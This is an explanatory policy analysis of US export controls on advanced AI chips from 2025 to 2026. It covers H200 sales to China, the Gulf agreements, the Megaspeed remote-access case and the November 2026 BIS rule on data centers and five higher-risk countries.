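A package can consist largely of products a company already sells. Salesforce's combines its existing cloud system, its data-management software, and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. The company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned of this weakness in June, writing in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Commerce might end up "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway." Judging the program requires knowing which sales would have failed without it, which the number of approved consortia doesn't show.

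### H200 sales to China

The administration also loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory.

BIS carried this out in January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, it had presumed that it would refuse applications to send such chips to China. It now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

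- The sales must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If a company had shipped a million of a chip at home, it could send at most 500,000.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia and certain other countries.
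- An independent US laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before they leave.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a seller ships the chips directly from Taiwan, or if a Chinese company wants them for a data center in another country. To qualify, Taiwanese-made chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government can charge a 25 percent tariff on arrival. Trump imposed that tariff the day before the BIS rule took effect. Taxing the chips as imports also helps legally, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Warner Norcross + Judd's *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs* discusses the tariffs and the new export opportunities together.

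Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports. Beijing was encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips, so a US license did not guarantee a sale.

### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

The main argument for promoting exports is that countries unable to get American chips will buy Huawei's instead. That could happen soon only if Huawei had enough chips to sell abroad, and the evidence from 2025 suggests that it did not.

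Some of that evidence came from the administration. In June 2025, Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. Even if Huawei had exported all 200,000, that would have been only 40 percent of the number the UAE alone reportedly expected to import each year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Humain said it wanted to buy that many from Nvidia, and Huawei would have had to serve its much larger home market first.

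Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but was offering only a few thousand of an older Ascend chip and had not completed any deals. BIS's warning about Ascend chips may have discouraged some buyers, though the small quantities suggest that supply was a problem anyway.

The Gulf agreements are also evidence against the argument. The UAE promised large investments in the United States and accepted restrictions on who could use the chips. It would have had less reason to accept those terms if it had received a comparable offer from China.

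The argument is stronger for small buyers. A government that needs 3,000 chips for a national AI project could realistically buy from Huawei, and it might stay with Huawei when it expands. Chinese companies can also compete without exporting chips, by offering cloud services or free models that run on American hardware. Competition from China is a better reason to help smaller countries buy American chips and services than to approve hundreds of thousands of chips for the Gulf.

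H200 sales to China could help either side in this competition. Administration officials have argued that selling American chips in China would take sales from Huawei and leave it less money for development. But if Chinese companies bought more from Nvidia, Huawei might have more chips left to export.

### Security standards and data centers abroad

Critics of the Gulf agreements worried about security from the beginning. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, complained in May 2025 that it was unclear how the Saudi and Emirati governments would keep the chips from China. David Sacks replied that smuggling would be easy to detect because Nvidia's most advanced systems come in racks that weigh about two tons, and an inspector could visit a data center and count them.

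This is a reasonable answer to concerns about theft of hardware from a large, known site, but an inspector can't tell by counting racks who is using them over a network. The Qatar deal's conditions on remote access address that problem.

Another objection is that separate deals weaken common standards. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, data center operators seeking advance approval would have had to meet the same published security requirements. In the UAE, BIS instead considers each company's "compliance capabilities and track record" along with US national security and foreign policy interests. This lets BIS adapt the conditions to the buyer, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company won approval by meeting a security standard or because its government bargained well.

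The standards may not differ much in practice. Commerce described Qatar's security requirements as similar to those in earlier deals in the region, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become a template for other partners.

Individual deals also invite suspicion of favoritism. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, and some members of Congress have raised concerns about his financial ties to Trump. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said the July 2026 decision "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme." The White House denied any conflict of interest. A worldwide rule would have left less room to favor one company, though political influence would still have been possible.

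Critics also object to putting so much computing power abroad. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help with Iran did not necessarily show that it could "keep a data center secure." A foreign government can also put pressure on a data center within its borders, whoever owns it.

The administration replies that American companies will operate much of the capacity and that the UAE will match its own projects with investment in the United States. If the UAE keeps that promise, the agreements could increase computing power in both countries. Regardless of that investment, the safety of the chips in Abu Dhabi depends on the operators' security measures and on how closely BIS checks them.

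## The search for a replacement and the rule of November 2026

### The draft of February 2026

The Commerce Department promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not send a draft to the White House for review until late February 2026. According to Bloomberg and Reuters, the draft would have required US approval for chip exports to nearly every country, with stricter checks for larger orders. An order of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through a fairly simple review. Larger buyers would have needed clearance before their suppliers applied for a license. If one company wanted more than 200,000 chips in one country, that country's government would have had to make security commitments, and the United States would have expected investment in American AI infrastructure in return.

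Commerce denied that it was reviving the AI Diffusion Rule and said officials were discussing how to formalize the approach they had used in the Gulf agreements. The denial was partly fair, because the reported tiers depended on the size of an order rather than a list of favored countries. But the draft shared the old rule's most disputed feature, a license requirement that applied to all countries, including allies.

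Reuters reported that Commerce withdrew the draft in mid-March. Exporters continued to rely on BIS's May 2025 promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which remained in the regulations.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

That promise had also left some exporters unsure whether they could sell advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that such sales still required a license, as they had since November 17, 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The requirement applied wherever the subsidiary was located. *Enforcement pause has limits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples of such locations.

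The confusion arose because the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement had also covered Chinese subsidiaries. Once BIS stopped enforcing it, an exporter could argue that no enforced provision applied to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia. If that argument was correct, Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia's newest chips without licenses for a year. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed.

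BIS had a reasonable legal case, because it had written the 2023 requirement as a control on certain buyers, separate from its lists of destinations. But it took more than a year to say publicly that the requirement still applied, and meanwhile some companies read the enforcement pause more broadly. The number of chips they sold on that reading is unknown.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

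The May statement concerned sales. A Chinese company could still rent advanced AI chips in a foreign data center because BIS did not regard remote access as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. An export meant sending someone hardware, software or technology, whereas a cloud customer receives the results of a computation while the chips stay where they are. In its 2025 policy statement on AI training, BIS had warned about some military uses but had not restricted most commercial rentals.

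Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. He told Congress that the existing system gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions. The House passed the bill, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, became the best-known case. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. BIS's position generally allowed such rentals. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of illegally diverting Nvidia chips to China, but this is unproven. In a separate case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

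Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). At a Senate hearing on December 3, he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

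BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, a few days after the resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea behind it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the measure as long expected, and Lawler had proposed his bill the year before.

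### The new requirement for data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. It refers to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI," the administration's official term under an executive order.

The main new control applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows the facility will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS will decide applications case by case.

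BIS set the threshold at more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to cross the threshold.

Suppose a data center operator in Poland orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. A seller that knows of the plan needs a license, even though Poland is not a restricted destination. If the operator plans to rent the company only 700, the seller doesn't need one. If the operator starts with Polish customers and signs the Chinese company a year later, the operator itself must get a license before renting it the 1,000 chips.

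As the last case shows, BIS brought rentals under export law by controlling the shipment of the chips and later changes in their use, which the EAR can treat as transfers even if the chips never move. It did not declare all remote access to be an export. Wiley therefore concluded that the rule narrows the earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two provisions that make the control harder to avoid. Operators must add up the computing power of "linked" data centers, those networked to share work as one system. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the threshold. Suppliers also cannot use the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled US parts.

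The threshold is low compared with what developers need to train the most advanced models. At 16-bit precision, 758 H100s have a combined peak speed of about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights. But BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which takes fewer chips than training them. The limit will also allow fewer chips over time, since each newer chip uses up more of it.

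A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for serving a finished model to many users.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it did not think they posed the same security threat. The exemption spares ordinary businesses, but it could be difficult to enforce because the same chips can train a language model. An operator would need to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

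Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue, or they "face future export restrictions." Applying by then isn't enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS decides. The threat of future restrictions probably reflects a limit of the new control. An operator that already has all its chips and changes nothing may not be making a new export or transfer, but BIS can still threaten its future supply.

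### Five countries and an exclusion for US companies

The second control, aimed at physical diversion, requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS described these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." All five were in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle group, but BIS has not brought back that rule's country limits. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

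US-headquartered companies and foreign subsidiaries of US parents can receive chips in these countries without this license. The supplier must report the shipments, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that the filings are monthly. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there would need one. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Japanese company could have sought the same advance approval as Microsoft.

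The exclusion makes sense if US companies are easier for BIS to supervise, and it also gives them a commercial advantage. They are still subject to the rule on remote access, so a US cloud company in Malaysia that wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer faces the data center requirement.

BIS also warned that it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, require more licenses for chips or downgrade those countries' status in the export control system. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List.

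The third control concerns chip production. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips designed for data centers, unless they can show otherwise in one of several approved ways. BIS reduced the number of approved ways for chips whose designers are in countries that face a license requirement. This is meant to stop companies in those countries from having advanced chips made elsewhere without US oversight.

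### What BIS removed and what it kept

The same rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed:

- the worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips;
- the control on the weights of advanced closed AI models;
- several license exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

BIS replaced the worldwide license requirement with its earlier lists of restricted destinations and added the five new countries. A seller can again send H100s to Poland, India or Switzerland without a license if no prohibited buyer or use is involved.

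The United States no longer has an export control specifically on model weights. The old control had encouraged companies to keep weights in secure facilities when they stored them abroad, although it could not have directly stopped thieves, who would not have applied for a license.

BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, a decision Morrison Foerster called a major development. One is a license exception for advanced chip manufacturing, which helps companies move chips through their international supply chains. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which lets BIS require a license for a shipment from Taiwan to Brazil, or for a later change in how a data center uses the chips.

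The removal ended the uncertainty about future exports that GAO's decision in May had increased. It probably did not settle the status of shipments made while the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the regulations, because repealing a regulation does not normally erase earlier violations. A case over one of those shipments now looks even less likely, since BIS stated in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced."

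### Reactions to the rule

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said it showed that the United States was serious about closing loopholes, and that its most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." US policy is less consistent than his statement suggests, because BIS considers applications to sell H200s to customers in China under the January 2026 rule, and it will consider applications to rent those customers chips abroad. Some senators want tighter limits, and Tang reported that one proposal would let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China.

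Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questioned BIS's capacity to enforce the rule, its selection of countries and the cost of compliance. Compliance is demanding because data centers must look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership among their customers, and a customer that resells computing power may have many customers of its own. A Chinese company using a local shell company could pass a simple address check.

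The choice of countries is easier to defend in Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed operates, than in Brazil. Any short list also gives smugglers a reason to move their orders to countries not on it. A worldwide license requirement would have avoided this problem but imposed paperwork on many honest buyers. BIS can add countries, but only after it notices that orders have moved.

The drafting of the rule was also unusual. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, directed the work and wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Outside involvement does not weaken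 the rule legally, but it could cause practical difficulties because BIS staff will have to interpret and enforce provisions that others drafted.

The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS had made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that rented out chips before November 2026 could argue that it had followed BIS's own advice in the 2009 and 2014 opinions. If BIS now treats some of those projects as past violations, the companies that financed or serviced them could also face scrutiny under General Prohibition 10.

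BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, and can revise the rule afterward. Morrison Foerster expects the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and the method for adding up linked data centers to be important to companies. Operators with existing Chinese customers cannot put off acting until BIS decides on revisions, because their 90 days run out less than a month after the comment period closes.
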